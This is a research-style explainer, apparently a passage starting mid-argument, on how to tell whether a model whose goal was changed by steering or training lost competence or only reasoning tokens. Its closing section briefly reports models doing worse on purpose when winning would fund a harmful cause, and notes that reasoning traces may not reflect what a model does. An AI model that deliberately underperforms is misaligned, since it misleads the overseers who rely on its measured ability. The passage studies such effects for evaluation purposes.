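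Comparing accuracy before and after training can't test that explanation. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model to the trained one, but doesn't account for reasoning length. A model that reasons for half as long and a model that reasons badly could show the same drop.

Training can also change the length of a model's outputs with little effect on accuracy, as Moonshot's Toggle method did. Or it can raise accuracy while changing which problems get the most tokens, as distillation did in smaller models trained to imitate R1.

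### Edits that change how long a model thinks

The third method, activation steering, changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that software adds a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. The weights stay the same.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a vector that controls the length of reasoning. They recorded activations after each model had read a mathematics question but before it had started to reason. A simple linear formula could predict the number of reasoning tokens from these activations, with correlations above 0.8. They then subtracted the average activation on the easiest questions from the averages on four harder levels. The four differences pointed in nearly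 the same direction, and grew with difficulty. Sheng and colleagues averaged them into one vector, r, and added it at every layer and position:

h′ = h + λ × r

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the new one and λ is the steering strength. This λ is unrelated to the length penalty. Negative values of λ generally shortened the reasoning and positive values lengthened it, mainly by changing how likely the model was to produce the marker that ends it.

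These are the results for two models on GPQA Diamond:

| Steering strength | Tokens, 32B model | Accuracy, 32B model | Tokens, 14B model | Accuracy, 14B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 266 | 17.4% | 886 | 15.4% |
| −0.1 | 1,613 | 19.1% | 3,910 | 23.2% |
| −0.05 | 4,696 | 44.7% | 6,035 | 44.3% |
| 0 | 5,881 | 55.8% | 6,366 | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 6,810 | 59.8% | 5,927 | 51.6% |
| 0.2 | 7,274 | 54.3% | 5,137 | 50.2% |

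Thinking less can't explain all of the lost accuracy. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and strong negative steering took both models below that. They may have failed to give an answer in the required form. The 14B model also scored 6 points higher at 0.2 than at −0.05, even though it wrote about 900 fewer tokens. So the vector affects something besides length, and some of the lost accuracy is probably damage from the edit.

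In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) present a way to shorten a model's reasoning with less loss of accuracy. They built a vector from the difference between a model's activations before and after it had settled on the right answer. Adding the vector throughout the reasoning made it 31% shorter, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. They then trained the model's earlier layers to reproduce the vector's effect on the activations without adding it, aiming for the full effect only once the model would already answer correctly if forced to answer. On five sets of mathematics problems, the trained model's reasoning was 20 to 24% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points.

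Most of the original loss may therefore have come from stopping at the wrong time, though the two versions also differed in strength. The vector's direction also mattered. After the same training with a random vector of equal size, the model's reasoning was slightly longer on one of these sets. The results also depended on what the model was trained to copy. When Jayabahu and Adeleke trained only for movement along the halt vector and let the rest of the activation drift, the strongest version wrote 43% more and its accuracy fell from 81% to 57%.

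Other edits reduce checking. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used one network to describe a model's activations in words, replaced predictions of doubt with predictions that the solution would continue, and used a second network to turn the edited description back into activations. The resulting vector cut tokens by 45.8% on easy mathematics problems and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Many of the checks it removed were pointless, but because the vector was fixed, it also removed checks that would have caught a mistake.

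Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, suspected that vectors for reflection also contain some of the signal for general reasoning. They removed the part of that signal they could measure and steered only the layers that responded stably. On 350 mathematics problems not used to build the vector, the model used 23.4% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

All four studies changed how many tokens a model used, but the model's goal was still to answer the same question. None of them therefore shows that a developer can replace a model's goal.

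### Edits that change what a model is doing

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer. The researchers gave a coding model prompts with two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and filled in the code for the earlier tasks. They found that 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, encoded the next task. They could read the task from these heads before the model began to write the code for it. They could also transplant the task from a Python program into a C++ one, and the model then carried it out in C++.

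In the main test, 250 attention heads read the stored representation of a different task list while the rest of the model read the original. The model switched to the other list's next task about 94% of the time. The researchers also replaced the heads' queries with queries from a run that had already completed one more task. The model then skipped that task about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when they did this to random heads.

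This works because the model repeatedly reads its aim from the instructions instead of carrying it forward from one token to the next, so the aim can be replaced in one place. That is encouraging for retargeting, but these aims were short written instructions, and editing the prompt would have had the same effect. An aim that training has built into the weights may have no text to replace.

The experiment also didn't measure how much competence remained. The language model that judged the results gave credit for partial implementations, so 94% is how often the tested model changed direction, not how often it wrote working code.

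Steering a model can reduce its ability. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that steering often works less well than prompting, which has strong effects at some tokens and hardly any at others. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often preserved more general ability than steering continuously, for a similar change in behaviour.

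### Measuring at matched token counts

To find out how much of a lower score comes from spending less, a researcher can give the changed model its old number of tokens back:

1. Choose problems that the model needs to solve under both goals. Measure the original model's score and the tokens it uses on each problem.
2. Change the goal. Check that it has changed with a separate choice that takes only a few tokens.
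3. Measure the score and tokens again, letting the model stop when it likes.
4. Restore the original token count, problem by problem, and measure the score a third time. Matching only the average could give the extra tokens to easy problems that don't need them.

The drop in the score then splits into two parts:

A_old(T_old) − A_new(T_new) = [A_new(T_old) − A_new(T_new)] + [A_old(T_old) − A_new(T_old)]

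A is accuracy, T is the number of tokens, and "old" and "new" refer to the model before and after the change. The first bracket is the part due to effort allocation, which the extra tokens recover, and the second is the part that remains.

Here are two invented examples:

| Measurement | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change, at 4,000 tokens | 80% | 80% |
| After the change, at 1,500 tokens | 62% | 62% |
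| After the change, back at 4,000 tokens | 78% | 63% |
| Points lost through allocation | 16 | 1 |
| Points still missing | 2 | 17 |

Both models lost 18 points. In the first model, allocation accounts for 16 of those points, so its competence is nearly intact. The other 2 points may be noise, because with 500 problems and one attempt at each, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points either way if the attempts are independent.

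The second model barely improves. Before concluding that it has lost competence, the researcher should try 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. If the score climbs back to 80%, the model can still do the work but needs more tokens, as we'd expect if the change of goal made some of its shortcuts useless. If the score stays near 63%, the loss looks more like damage. In a real case, the model wrote 43% more under one version of the halt vector while its accuracy collapsed, so the loss didn't come from writing fewer tokens.

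It also helps to test the original model with a 1,500-token limit. If it scores about 64%, the changed model is 2 points behind at both 1,500 and 4,000 tokens. If it scores 72%, the changed model is 10 points behind at 1,500 tokens but only 2 behind at 4,000, so the change has mostly affected how many tokens it needs to reach an answer.

Comparing models at a single token budget can therefore mislead. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares a model trained to think more briefly with its original across a range of budgets. At about 8,000 tokens, the concise model solved 27 more hard problems than the original, with an interval from 1 to 53. At about 32,000 tokens the two were level, and with no limit the original solved more.

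Reasoning length can also distort comparisons of internal activity. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tracked how activations changed during reasoning. The activations seemed to take a less direct path on harder problems, but only because the reasoning was longer. After adjustment for length, the path was more direct than on easier problems.

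### Getting the tokens back

Raising a model's token limit isn't enough, because the model may not use the extra tokens. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000.

A more forceful method is budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes. When the model is about to end its reasoning, software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". This reliably produces more text, but the addition may be useless or even harmful. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) used a similar method on models distilled from R1. Average reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, and accuracy steadily fell, apparently because the additions often overwrote useful partial work. Nobody had changed those models' goals, so if a retargeted model showed the same drop, it would be easy to wrongly blame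 the retargeting.

Reasoning that a model is forced to produce can be about as accurate as reasoning it produces naturally. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared the two at similar lengths in a 32B model. At 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 54.2% for natural reasoning and 53.8% for forced reasoning. At 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, it was 47.3% and 48.2%, respectively.

Researchers can check the method by first trying it on the original model, cutting its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and then extending it to 4,000. If the original model doesn't get back to about 80%, the method can't show what the changed model is capable of.

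A gentler option is to train the model to follow a requested length before changing its goal. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) combined safety training with the instruction "Think for n tokens", where n varied at random from 0 to 4,000. After changing the goal, the researcher could request the length the model used before, provided the model still follows the instruction.

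The token count should include the answer as well as the reasoning. When Sheng and colleagues doubled the raw score of the end-of-reasoning marker in a 7B model, its reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its answers grew from 386 to 5,795, so it wrote more overall. Accuracy fell from 92% to 56%.

### Other ways the test can mislead

The new task may be harder than the old one. If a model that wrote fast code now has to write code that is both fast and easy to read, its score might drop because of the extra requirement, and more tokens might not raise it. One control is to give a second copy of the original model the new goal as a plain instruction. If that copy also scores 63% at 4,000 tokens, there's no reason to think the edit or the further training damaged anything. A better control is to use two goals that need the same skill, such as reaching the red door or the blue door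 in the same mazes, at equal distances.

The old goal may also still determine how the model uses its tokens. The coding model might correctly identify readability as its new goal, but still use 2,500 of its 4,000 tokens looking for ways to save a millisecond. Restoring the tokens would barely raise its score, so it would look like the second model in the table, even though the problem is still how it allocates tokens. Similarly, the people described earlier kept attending to a colour that no longer earned a reward.

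The model's reasoning may show whether it is still following the old goal of speed, but a trace doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. A more reliable test is to vary how much speed there is to gain while keeping the readability problem the same. If the model's token use changes with the possible speed gain, the old goal is still influencing it. The researcher can then tell the model how many tokens to use on each part of the job. If readability improves, the model was already able to improve it.

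A model might also do worse because it is averse to the new goal, much as models wrote worse entries when winning would fund a harmful cause. Extra tokens wouldn't fix that either. Giving the model the same problem with a neutral purpose would show whether it can still solve it.
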